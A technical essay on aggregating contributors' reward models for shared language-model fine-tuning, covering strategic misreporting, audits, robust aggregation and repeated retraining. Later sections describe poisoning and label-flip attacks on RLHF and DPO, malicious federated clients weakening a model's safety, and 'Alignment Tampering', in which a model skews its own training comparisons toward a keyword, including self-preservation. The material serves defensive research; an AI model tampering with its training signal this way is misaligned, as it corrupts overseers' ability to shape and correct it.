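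Witt and colleagues prove that participants earn the most under the new rule by reporting honestly, provided that most others are honest too and that identical observations occur together more often than chance and different ones less often. They tested the rule on the fine-tuning of language models in four areas, including finance and medicine, treating the direction of each parameter's change as a report. Honest participants received the highest rewards, those who did no work received about zero, and those who reversed their updates received strongly negative rewards.

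An honest minority would look like the last group. Suppose each prompt comes with a detailed and a brief answer, labeled A and B at random, and contributors report the label they prefer. Two trauma hospitals with the same preference always match on the same prompt and match half the time on unrelated prompts, so each earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. An honest cancer hospital with the opposite preference never matches them on the same prompt, so it earns $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. It could earn 0.5 by reporting the label it doesn't prefer.

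Peer prediction works better for questions with a common answer, such as whether a medical claim is correct. An operator could also use it within one hospital to reward staff for careful comparisons, but only on questions where the staff have similar preferences.

### Honest groups that fail the checks

People often contradict themselves without trying to deceive anyone. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, April 2026) examined two datasets in which people rated prompts or responses from 0 to 100. When one person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two equally dangerous requests about a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

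When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from the dataset on harmful prompts, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters had given harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so excluding them made the overall judgment stricter. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which leaves operators without a simple way to screen for it. The researchers did not test whether the filtering produces better reward models.

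Inconsistent answers from a group's members can also make an honest reward model look exaggerated. If members with a true gap of 1 pay attention only half the time during the audit, they choose the better response about 62% of the time instead of 73%, as if the gap were 0.47. The operator would conclude that the group had more than doubled its scores. Showing members some pairs twice, with the order reversed, would help reveal this problem.

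Cai and Li's method for finding careless users could also discard labels from careful contributors. They show people responses from a stronger and a weaker language model, and treat anyone who doesn't favor the stronger model often enough as inattentive. But a contributor with unusual tastes might have good reasons to prefer the weaker model's answers.

Even a fairly accurate check can flag as many honest contributors as dishonest ones. If 2 of 20 contributors distort their scores, and a check flags 90% of distorted submissions and 10% of honest ones, the operator can expect 1.8 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones. Running several checks produces more false alarms if contributors are flagged for failing any one of them. With four independent checks of this kind, 34% of honest contributors would fail at least one.

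### What an audit can justify

A single surprising result is enough reason for the operator to show the contributing group the responses with unexpected scores and ask for an explanation or more comparisons. Answering takes an honest group little effort and gives it a chance to fix a training error that would have hurt its own members.

The operator needs evidence about the size of the gaps between a contributor's scores before lowering its weight. If fresh comparisons suggest that the contributor has doubled the gaps, the operator can halve its scores without deciding whether the doubling was deliberate. It should first check that the members in the audit judged consistently, since careless answers would lead it to halve an honest group's influence. These corrections also weaken the guarantee behind VCG payments, because the proof assumes that the operator maximizes welfare according to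 the scores it received.

Before imposing a penalty, the operator should find the same discrepancy in a second random sample of members, and the discrepancy should be larger than the differences between honestly trained reward models. The operator has to announce this rule in advance, since the penalty is meant to deter misreporting. On matters of taste, differing from other contributors should not count as evidence of misreporting.

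Excluding a group also leaves out the preferences of its members, who may have known nothing about the distortion. The operator should reserve exclusion for conduct that genuine preferences could not explain, such as switching reward models after the audit or rewarding a meaningless marker that the members do not recognize. Even then, the operator can exclude only the submitted reward model and train a replacement on new comparisons from the members.

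## Bounding the damage when contributors are only approximately truthful

Audits miss small distortions, and payments lose some of their force when training falls short of the best model. An operator can therefore expect contributors to be approximately truthful at best, which can mean three different things:

- Small gains: no contributor can gain more than a small amount by misreporting. A rule with this property is approximately strategyproof.
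- Close reports: every score that a contributor submits is near its true score.
- A corrupt minority: most contributors are honest, and the rest may submit anything.

### Why none of these conditions implies another

Suppose five contributors all prefer response $a$ to response $b$, and the operator takes a majority vote. The rule is strategyproof, so no contributor can gain by voting falsely. But if all five vote for $b$, $b$ wins, and none of them alone can change the result by switching to an honest vote. Every report is then false and everyone gets the worse response, even though the possible gain from a false vote is zero.

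Contributors may report almost truthfully even when they could gain a lot by misreporting. Suppose an operator adds up the submitted scores and charges nothing. Two scrupulous hospitals might submit scores within 0.01 of the truth, although the cancer hospital could gain about 0.11 by submitting (1, 0, 0). Neither hospital is exactly honest, so this example has no honest majority. Even when nine contributors out of ten are honest, the tenth can submit scores far from the truth and gain a lot.

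VCG payments don't keep reports near the truth, because a contributor loses very little from a misreport that barely changes the model. As in the earlier example, the contributor's loss equals the drop in net welfare. By the derivation of the closed-form solution, this drop is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\tilde\pi$ is the resulting model and $\pi^*$ is the best one.

Suppose honest submissions produce a model that gives a certain harmful answer once in a million replies. The penalty weight is 0.2, and a contributor of size 1 raises its score for this answer from 0 to 1. This makes the answer 148 times as common, but the contributor loses only about 0.0001. If three contributors do this, each expecting the others to be honest, the model gives the harmful answer 77% of the time.

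For reports to stay near the truth, a contributor's loss from misreporting has to grow with the misreport's distance from the truth, whichever scores the contributor changes and whatever the others submit. Suppose a misreport at distance $d$ lowers the contributor's utility by at least $c\,d^2$, and errors elsewhere in the process can raise the utility of lying relative to truth-telling by at most $\varepsilon$. Lying can then benefit the contributor only if $c\,d^2 < \varepsilon$, so a contributor that maximizes its utility stays within $\sqrt{\varepsilon/c}$ of the truth. With $c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that distance is 0.1. VCG payments alone do not guarantee a useful value of $c$, because distorting the score of a rare answer barely lowers the contributor's utility. Random audits could provide one if the operator also checks rare answers and the fines grow with the distortion.

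### Noisy scores with payments

An operator may not use exactly the scores that a group submits. For example, it may estimate how much a group values a model by averaging the scores of a sample of responses. Sun and colleagues prove a bound for this case, and their result is about submitted reward models. If the scores the operator uses differ from the submitted ones by at most $e$ for every response, and the operator maximizes net welfare and charges VCG payments, Theorem 4.12 limits what a group of size $w$ can gain by misreporting its reward model:

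$$\text{gain} \leq 2we.$$

A group of 100 members with an error of 0.02 can gain at most $2 \times 100 \times 0.02 = 4$. The group's value from any model is at most 100, which it reaches if every member gives every response the maximum score of 1.

The proof compares two versions of net welfare. Let $J(\pi)$ be net welfare calculated from the group's true scores, and $\hat J(\pi)$ net welfare calculated from the scores the operator uses when the group is honest. They differ by at most $we$ for any model. If $\hat\pi$ is the best model for $\hat J$ and $\pi^*$ the best for $J$, then

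$$J(\hat\pi) \;\geq\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - we \;\geq\; \hat J(\pi^*) - we \;\geq\; J(\pi^*) - 2we.$$

The group's utility is $J$ minus a term it cannot influence. If the group reports honestly, its utility is within $2we$ of the maximum, so misreporting can increase it by at most $2we$.

Under a KL penalty, the possible gain is often much smaller, because net welfare is nearly flat near its maximum. A second-order expansion gives a bound of $w^2e^2/(2\beta)$. For a contributor of size 1 with an error of 0.02 and a penalty weight of 0.2, this is 0.001, compared with 0.04 from the theorem. For the group of 100, it is 0.1 instead of 4, if the operator also raises the penalty weight a hundredfold to match the group's size.

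Like the basic guarantee for VCG payments, the theorem assumes that the operator finds the exact best model. Any shortfall in training adds to the bound. The error limit must hold for every possible response, including the unfamiliar ones on which reward models tend to make large errors. The noise in one group's scores must also not depend on what another group submits.

Sun and colleagues conclude that groups will tend to be honest if finding the best misreport would cost them more than $2we$. This is less reassuring for large groups, because the possible gain from misreporting rises with the number of members, while the cost of training one more reward model does not.

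A related result, Lemma D.2, shows that if every score the operator uses is within $e$ of the truth, net welfare falls by at most $2e$ times the combined size of all groups. The proof doesn't depend on the source of the errors, so the bound also covers deliberate distortions of up to $e$, and it holds without payments. The bound can be very loose. When both hospitals lower their worst score from 0.3 to 0, the bound is 1.2, but net welfare falls by only 0.028.

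Payments can keep the gains from misreporting small without keeping reports close to the truth, as the harmful answer showed. The two results together therefore do not establish that little welfare is lost. An operator that wants to use Lemma D.2 needs separate evidence, such as an audit, that the submitted scores are close to the true ones.

### Estimated rewards without payments

Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the gain from misreporting without charging anyone, but their contributors submit comparison labels instead of reward models. As with the median of exact weights, they assume that scores are linear in $d$ known features, that the achievable feature levels form a box, and that there is no drift penalty. The operator now has to estimate the weights. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates), works as follows:

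1. For each contributor $i$, the operator finds the weights $\hat\theta_i$ that make its $n$ recorded choices most likely.
2. It draws a confidence set around them, containing every $\theta$ with
$$(\theta - \hat\theta_i)^\top \Sigma_i\, (\theta - \hat\theta_i) \leq f^2, \qquad f \approx \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$
Here $k$ is the number of contributors and $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the contributor's comparisons, where $x$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. The set is narrow for features that the comparisons vary often and wide for features that they rarely vary.
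3. It takes one set of weights from each confidence set and computes the median for each feature. All possible choices together give a set of possible medians.
4. For each model, it works out the expected score under the least favorable of these medians, and it picks the model for which this worst case is best.

Suppose three contributors have estimated weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on detail, each with a margin of error of 0.3. The median then lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the operator raises detail to its upper limit. With a margin of 0.6, the median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1. If detail can range from −1 to 1, any level except 0 might do harm, so the operator chooses 0.

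This caution gives contributors a reason to exaggerate. If the middle contributor labels its pairs as if its weight were 0.8, the lowest possible median rises from −0.1 to 0.2. The operator then sets detail to 1, and the contributor gains 0.5. Exaggerating works only because the contributor's true weight, 0.5, is smaller than the margin of error. As more data shrink the margin, only contributors with weaker preferences about detail can still gain this way, and they gain less.

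Theorem 4.1 states the general bound. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and whatever labels the others submit, contributor $i$ can gain at most

$$\text{constant} \times \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_{\pi} \sqrt{z_\pi^\top\, \Sigma_i^{-1} z_\pi},$$

where $z_\pi$ lists the average feature levels of the responses that model $\pi$ gives. Halving the possible gain takes about four times as many comparisons. The constant can be large, because near-certain choices reveal little about the size of a score gap. It contains the factor $2 + e^{s} + e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the largest possible score. This factor is about 5 when $s$ is 1, but about 150 when $s$ is 5.

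The coefficient $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the contributor's comparisons cover the models that the operator might choose. Suppose every comparison varies detail by one unit, but only one in a hundred also varies tone, independently of detail. For a model with detail at 1 and neutral tone, the square root is 1. For a model with both at 1, it is about 10, so the operator would need a hundred times as many comparisons to get the same bound.

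If the best model had a neutral tone, an operator that only wanted to find this model could mostly ignore the shortage of data on tone. The shortage still matters for the bound on gains, because honesty has to be nearly the best choice whatever the others submit. Their labels could make the operator's choice of tone depend on a tiny change in one contributor's estimate, and that contributor could then exploit the uncertainty. The comparisons therefore have to cover every model that some combination of submissions might produce. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that for a weaker guarantee, under which honesty is nearly the best choice if everyone else is honest, the comparisons need to cover only the model that results when everyone is honest.

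Theorem 4.2 limits the loss of average welfare per contributor when everyone is honest. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is at most

$$A\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; B\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \kappa_i^*,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants and $\kappa_i^*$ is the same coverage measure as $\kappa_i$, but for the welfare-maximizing model alone. The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the average. It shrinks as more contributors join, if their preferences are independent draws from a population in which the two agree. The second term comes from estimation error. It contains the factor $k$ because the proof adds up the effect of each contributor's error on the median. If the number of contributors rises from 10 to 100, the first term falls by a factor of about three, but each contributor has to label about a hundred times as many pairs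 to keep the second term from growing.

The same kind of bound applies if contributors exaggerate but don't reverse any preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration can only help welfare, since it stops the operator from mistaking the sign of a weight. This is true in the example with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, where everyone likes detail. But if the first contributor's weight is −5, the middle contributor's exaggeration still moves detail from 0 to 1, and total welfare falls from 0 to −3.6. The loss comes from the gap between the median and the average, which the first term of the bound allows for.

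An operator that receives a finished reward model knows neither $n$ nor $\Sigma_i$, so it cannot construct the confidence set. It could treat the submitted weights as exact, and the median would then be strategyproof under the same assumptions. But estimation error in the contributor's own training may still have given a weight the wrong sign, and the operator can no longer guard against this.

Asking contributors to report their own margins of error would give them another way to misreport. In the example with margins of 0.6, the middle contributor could claim a margin of 0.1 and gain 0.5, the same as it would by exaggerating. To keep the guarantee, the operator has to choose the pairs itself and collect labels from the group's members instead of accepting a finished reward model.

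### A corrupt minority

Incentives don't restrain a contributor that wants the shared model to fail, or one whose reward model an intruder has replaced. In either case, the operator needs a damage bound that holds for any submission.

If scores must lie between 0 and 1, even plain addition limits the damage a corrupt group can do. The proof of Lemma D.2 still works if each group has its own error limit, and a corrupt group's scores can be wrong by at most 1. Suppose there are ten groups of size 1, of which nine submit scores within 0.02 of the truth and one submits anything. Net welfare then falls by at most $2 \times (9 \times 0.02 + 1) = 2.36$. For comparison, the ten groups' combined value can never exceed 10. Without a cap on scores, the loss from one corrupt group has no such limit.

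Medians and trimmed means limit the damage without a cap. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Suppose nine honest contributors report weights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a tenth reports 100. The mean rises from 0.5 to 10.45. The trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest reports is 0.55, and so is the median.

When fewer than half of the reports are corrupt, the median stays within the range of the honest ones. In a large population with a corrupt share $q$, it lies between the $(\tfrac12 - q)/(1-q)$ and $\tfrac12/(1-q)$ quantiles of the honest reports. With 10% corrupt, these are roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles. With 45% corrupt, they are roughly the 9th and 91st, so the guarantee is much weaker well before $q$ reaches one half. A trimmed mean stays within the honest range as long as it discards at least a share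 $q$ of the reports at each end.

The guarantee applies to each score or weight separately. If honest weights follow a bell curve, a corrupt tenth of contributors can shift each median by about 0.14 standard deviations. Over 100 features, these shifts can combine to a Euclidean distance of about 1.4 standard deviations.

Some error remains even if the operator recruits many more contributors. Suppose 50 of 100 contributors submit reward models that favor detailed answers, 50 submit ones that favor brief answers, and the operator knows that 10 of the 100 are corrupt. The honest contributors may be split 50 to 40 in favor of detailed answers, or 50 to 40 in favor of brief ones. The submissions are the same in both cases, so any given rule produces the same estimate in both. The honest share that prefers detailed answers is 55.6% in the first case and 44.4% in the second, so the estimate must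 be wrong by at least about 5.6 percentage points in one of them. For small corrupt shares, this unavoidable error is about half the corrupt share. If half of the contributors are corrupt, that half can imitate an honest population with the opposite preferences.

### Corrupted comparisons

Most of the proofs for human feedback concern corrupt comparisons rather than corrupt contributors. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who inspects the data and then changes up to a share $q$ of the comparisons, altering labels, responses or both. The learner starts with a reward function that scores every response zero. In each round, it sets aside the share $q$ of the comparisons that are least likely under the current function and refits the function to the rest, until the fit stops improving. It then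 chooses a policy, which corresponds to the fine-tuned model. When the data cover some features poorly, it compares policies by their worst cases over a confidence set, as in the Pessimistic Median.

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the features. If the comparisons vary every feature enough, the loss grows almost in proportion to $q$. Under weaker conditions, which concern coverage of only the policy the learner wants to match, it grows with $\sqrt{q}$ or $q^{1/4}$. With 1% of the comparisons corrupt ($q = 0.01$), these three rates are about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by factors for the number of features and steps. The proofs require linear rewards, a lot of data and a known limit on $q$. Mandal and colleagues tested the method only in preliminary simulations of a simple grid world, and they name fine-tuning language models as a next step.

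Other methods make different assumptions about the corruption. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds a separate unknown error to each comparison's score gap and assumes that most of these errors are zero. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) extends proofs of this kind to data collected during training. It also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on comparisons without training a separate reward model.

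*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides the field into methods that assume a particular, possibly unrealistic, kind of noise and methods that guard against the worst distribution within some distance of the data. According to *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025) studied the second approach for both DPO and ordinary RLHF, using total variation distance. Within a total variation distance of 0.1, an attacker can move a tenth of the probability, which is much like corrupting a tenth of the comparisons.

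*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes defending DPO against deliberate attacks by removing the $K$ comparisons with the highest impact, or by giving such comparisons less weight. An operator that receives reward models has no individual comparisons to remove, so it can only reduce the weight of a contributor's scores or leave them out.

### Evidence from shared model updates

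Researchers have tested robust aggregation against malicious participants more thoroughly in federated learning, where participants submit model updates. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on updates from many clients and then sent it harmful requests. When no clients were malicious, about 91% of its responses passed a simple safety check. When 30% were malicious, 52% passed, whether the server averaged the updates or used a trimmed mean. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbors, raised this to 60%.

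Tao and colleagues explain that robust rules often assume that honest updates lie close together or that malicious ones stand out, and that neither assumption holds for the compact updates people use to fine-tune language models. Their filter, trained on labeled examples of honest and malicious updates, restored the figure to as much as 92%. An operator that collects reward models rarely has such examples, because contributors can honestly disagree about what counts as a good answer.

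Grouping participants offers a firmer guarantee. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) divide the participants into groups and train one policy per group. When an action is a number or a list of numbers, they take the geometric median of the groups' actions. They prove that an attack can move the result only a limited distance if there are fewer malicious participants than half the number of groups. When an action is a choice among separate options, they take a majority vote, which gives the same result as before the attack if there are few enough malicious participants.

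An operator could adapt this by training several language models on different groups of contributors and letting them vote between two draft answers. With 30 contributors in 10 groups, 4 corrupt contributors can spoil at most 4 of the 10 votes, which leaves a majority unspoiled. But 4 contributors are only 13% of the total, and training ten models removes most of the savings from sharing one.

### The cost to honest contributors with unusual preferences

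A rule that protects against the worst possible attacker has to limit the influence of any submission that an attacker might have sent, including honest ones. The median therefore treats an honest minority as it would treat a corrupt one. Suppose six trauma hospitals and four cancer hospitals all submit honestly, and the operator combines their scores for each answer before fine-tuning with a penalty weight of 0.2:

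| How the operator combines scores | Corrupt hospitals it withstands without a score cap | Each cancer hospital's value | Each trauma hospital's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.666 | 0.784 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 1 | 0.650 | 0.797 |
| Median | 4 | 0.447 | 0.932 |

The median equals the trauma hospitals' scores for every answer, as if the cancer hospitals had submitted nothing. Trimming one score at each end harms the cancer hospitals much less, but protects against only one corrupt hospital. Neither rule makes honesty the best choice, since a contributor can still exaggerate within the range the rule keeps.

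Removing unlikely comparisons has a similar effect. Suppose nine trauma hospitals and one cancer hospital label equal numbers of pairs, and each picks its preferred kind of answer 90% of the time. The detailed answer, which only the cancer hospital prefers, then wins 18% of the comparisons. If the operator fears that a tenth of the data is corrupt and drops the least likely tenth, it drops only wins for the detailed answer. That answer's share falls to 9%, although all the labels were honest. Half of its original wins came from the cancer hospital and half from the trauma hospitals' occasional exceptions.

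Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, point out that servers have trouble telling unusual honest clients from corrupt ones. Their method adjusts the clients' weights during training to minimize the weighted sum of their losses, and it gives some clients no weight. This suits their experiments, in which honest clients hold different examples but agree on the correct labels. With reward models, the method would shift weight toward the contributors that the shared model already serves well and could exclude the rest, whereas Srewa and colleagues' rule shifts weight toward neglected groups.

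The operator can reduce this drawback by planning for a realistic number of corrupt contributors. If it has verified ten hospitals' identities and capped their scores, it may reasonably prepare for one compromised submission instead of four. It can also apply trimming separately within groups of contributors with similar stated needs, so that it compares a cancer hospital's scores with those of other cancer hospitals. This works only if each group has several members and the operator checks who belongs to it, since corrupt contributors could otherwise join a small group and become its majority.

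## Running repeated rounds of submission and retraining

Every guarantee so far covers a single round, in which contributors submit once and the operator trains once. A shared model that stays in use will need retraining, and by then the contributors will have seen the last round's results and can revise their reward models in response. Their members' preferences may also have changed.

### Models that change their own training data

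Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the study of this feedback to a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt. In their framework, performative prediction, a model with parameters $\theta$ changes people's behavior once it is in use. The next data then come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the model. The function $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution map, and it has sensitivity $\varepsilon$ if

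$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \leq \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta'.$$

Here $W_1$ is the average distance that data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ on data point $z$, a stable point and an optimal point are

$$\theta_{\mathrm{st}} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{st}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

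A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss after people have reacted to it.

Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, illustrate the difference between stable and optimal points with a bank. Its model predicts that applicants with a certain feature will repay with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta$ and the rest with probability $\tfrac12 - \theta$. The true probabilities are $\tfrac12 \pm (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)$, so the predictions are partly self-fulfilling. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, a bank that starts at $\theta = 0$ and keeps retraining moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable point of 0.25, where its predictions of 75% and 25% are exactly right. At the optimal point of 0.33, the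 bank overstates the difference between the two groups but makes applicants' behavior more predictable, and its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point.

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges. Suppose the loss curves upward by at least $\gamma$ in every direction (strong convexity), and moving a data point by a distance of 1 changes the slope of the loss by at most $L$ (smoothness). Changing the model from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ then changes the slope of the average loss by at most $L\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. With curvature of at least $\gamma$, this moves the minimum by at most $1/\gamma$ times as much. Each round of retraining therefore gives

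$$\lVert\theta_{t+1} - \theta_{\mathrm{st}}\rVert \;\leq\; \frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta_t - \theta_{\mathrm{st}}\rVert.$$

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$, there is exactly one stable point, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. At or above that threshold, retraining may still converge, but in some cases it never does.

In one example, a platform chooses how strongly to promote a topic, $\theta$, from $-1$ to 1. Its payoff is $\theta$ times the readers' interest, minus an effort cost of $\theta^2/2$, and the readers' interest adjusts to $\varepsilon\theta$. A platform that takes current interest as given sets $\theta$ equal to it. Here $\gamma$ and $L$ are both 1. If $\varepsilon = 1.25$, promotion grows by a quarter each round until it reaches $-1$ or 1. If $\varepsilon = 0.75$, it shrinks by a quarter each round and approaches zero. But the platform's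 payoff after readers react is $0.75\theta^2 - 0.5\theta^2 = 0.25\theta^2$, which is lowest at zero, so retraining converges to the worst possible choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar example, in which retraining converges to the point of highest loss whenever the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/(2L)$ and $\gamma/L$.

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues extended the framework to several players in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022). Each player's data now depend on everyone's models, as when several navigation apps jointly shape commute times, an example from *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). Retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium if

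$$\rho = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\sum_i (\varepsilon_i L_i)^2} < 1,$$

where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\gamma$ for all the players' losses together. Two players whose individual ratios are 0.8 would each converge alone, but together they have $\rho \approx 1.13$ and lose the guarantee. At a stable equilibrium, each player's model is best for its current data. At a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain from a different model even after the data responded to it. The Nash equilibrium is the more informative of the two, but Narang and colleagues can find it efficiently only in games with a special structure (monotone games).

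### Contributors that keep revising

These results are about models that learn from data, so applying them to submitted reward models is again an argument by analogy. In the analogy, the contributors are the players, and each responds to the most recently deployed model.

In the earlier example of two parties whose reports between 0 and 1 are averaged, only the party with an ideal of 0.4 acted strategically. Now suppose the other party's ideal is 0.9 and the two take turns, each choosing its best report given the other's last one:

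| | Reports, free misreporting | Outcome | Reports, $c = 0.25$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.65 |
| First party revises | 0 and 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.9 | 0.525 |
| Second party revises | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 and 1 | 0.575 |
| First party revises again | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.55 |

After the last row, neither party wants to change its report. The penalty for misreporting brings the outcome only part of the way back to 0.65.

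The convergence theorem shows how the misreporting cost $c$ affects the process. Each party's loss has a curvature of $\tfrac12 + 2c$ in its own report, and moving the other party's report by 1 changes the slope of that loss by $\tfrac12$. The ratio of the slope change to the curvature is $1/(1+4c)$, which is below 1 for any positive $c$, so the reports of two parties converge. The condition for several players is stricter and requires $c$ above about 0.10. When $c = 0$, the ratio is exactly 1 and only the limits on reports stop the process. Without limits, the parties would report −0.1, 1.9, −1.1, 2.9 and so on, and the outcome would keep alternating between 0.4 and 0.9.

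With free misreporting, any two parties with ideals on opposite sides of 0.5 would end up at 0.5, the midpoint of the permitted range, so an operator can infer little from this outcome about what they want. The second party does much worse than under honesty because it could exaggerate by only 0.1, while the first party could exaggerate by 0.4. The second party's loss rises from 0.0625 to 0.16, and the first party's falls to 0.01. In general, two parties who misreport freely end up at the median of their two ideals and 0.5. An operator could get the same outcome in one round by using the strategyproof median with a fixed report at 0.5, and would also learn their true ideals.

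The two hospitals also settle on false reports. Without payments, the cancer hospital first submits (1, 0, 0), and the trauma hospital responds with (0, 1, 1). All three answers now have the same total score, so the operator ends up with the unmodified reference model. The cancer hospital then changes its report to (1, 1, 0), which reaches the equilibrium from the earlier worked example. Net welfare at this equilibrium is 1.392, lower than the 1.400 that the reference model gives without fine-tuning.

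An operator therefore cannot conclude that submissions are honest just because they have stopped changing. Limiting how much a contributor can revise its scores each round doesn't ensure honesty either. If the parties in the averaging example could move their reports by only 0.05 per round, they would still reach 0 and 1 after eight rounds.

The operator could also try to influence revisions by showing contributors a different model from the one it uses. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that an institution can lower its own loss this way. In their bank example with the same numbers, a bank that publishes $\theta = 1$ but secretly uses 0.4 cuts its squared error from 0.183 to 0.09, because applicants react to the published model. They also found that an institution's concern for its reputation is not enough to protect users. Contributors to a shared language model can detect this more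 easily than loan applicants, since they can query the deployed model and compare its answers with those of the version they were promised.

### Where language-model training breaks the assumptions

A language model's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the original theorem does not apply to language models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of the problem by making the distribution map depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. In the idealized closed-form solution, however, the operator's model changes smoothly with the scores. If no response's total score changes by more than $\delta$, at most $\delta/(2\beta)$ of the probability moves between responses, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight.

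The contributors' side is harder because a contributor's best submission can jump. The cancer hospital does best to submit 0 for the medium answer if the gap between the trauma hospital's scores for brief and detailed answers is just under 0.82, and 1 if the gap is just over 0.82. A tiny change in one submission can therefore cause the largest possible change in another, so the response has no finite sensitivity. A penalty that rises with the square of the distortion can smooth out such jumps if it is large enough.

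The original form of performative prediction also assumes that the data depend only on the current model. *Performative prediction in a stateful world* lets the data depend on earlier models too. Contributors can remember earlier rounds and plan for later ones. A group might accept a worse model this round to mislead others about its preferences, and its members' tastes may reflect years of using earlier versions. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also cite work by Kabra and Patel showing that retraining on limited data can end far from the optimum or fail to converge, even when the shifts in the data are simple.

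The operator can cause a further problem by using each round's model as the reference model for the next. The drift penalty then restrains each step but not the total distance. After $t$ rounds with unchanged submissions, the model is

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

as if the operator had trained once with a penalty weight of $\beta/t$. With honest hospitals, the medium answer's share rises from 69% after one round to 91% after two and 98% after three, though nobody has changed their mind. If the operator goes back to the original reference model each time, the share stays at 69%.

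### Honest changes in preference

A participant may also revise its reward model honestly, because using the fine-tuned model can change what people like, and the responses they compare often come from that model.

The direction in which a party revises its report is a clue to the cause. In the averaging example, a strategic party raises its report when the other's falls. People who grow used to what the model gives them instead move their reports toward the outcome. The clue is imperfect because people can also honestly tire of a style they see too often, which moves their reports away from the outcome.

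Adaptation can hide earlier misreporting. Suppose each party's ideal moves a tenth of the way toward the outcome every round. The parties' ideals converge on 0.65 if both report honestly, but if they misreport freely, the outcome is 0.5 and their ideals converge there. After 14 rounds of misreporting, the second party's ideal has dropped from 0.9 to 0.59. A satisfaction survey would look reassuring, although the parties never reported honestly after the first round.

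The comparisons can shift as well. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, for prompts containing the words "can you," its replies mentioning "AI" were better than its other replies. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's replies to 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of the resulting training pairs, only the preferred reply mentioned "AI," while in 0.12% only the rejected reply did. People who labeled the pairs showed nearly the same pattern.

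A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favor the keyword itself. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the language model with it, the share of replies mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. They found the same kind of effect for brand promotion, sexism and self-preservation when they used the reward model to pick the best of several replies. In a test closer to submitting a reward model to a shared process, they used reward models trained on the skewed comparisons to fine-tune two other language models that had no link between keyword and quality. The keyword's share rose less, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

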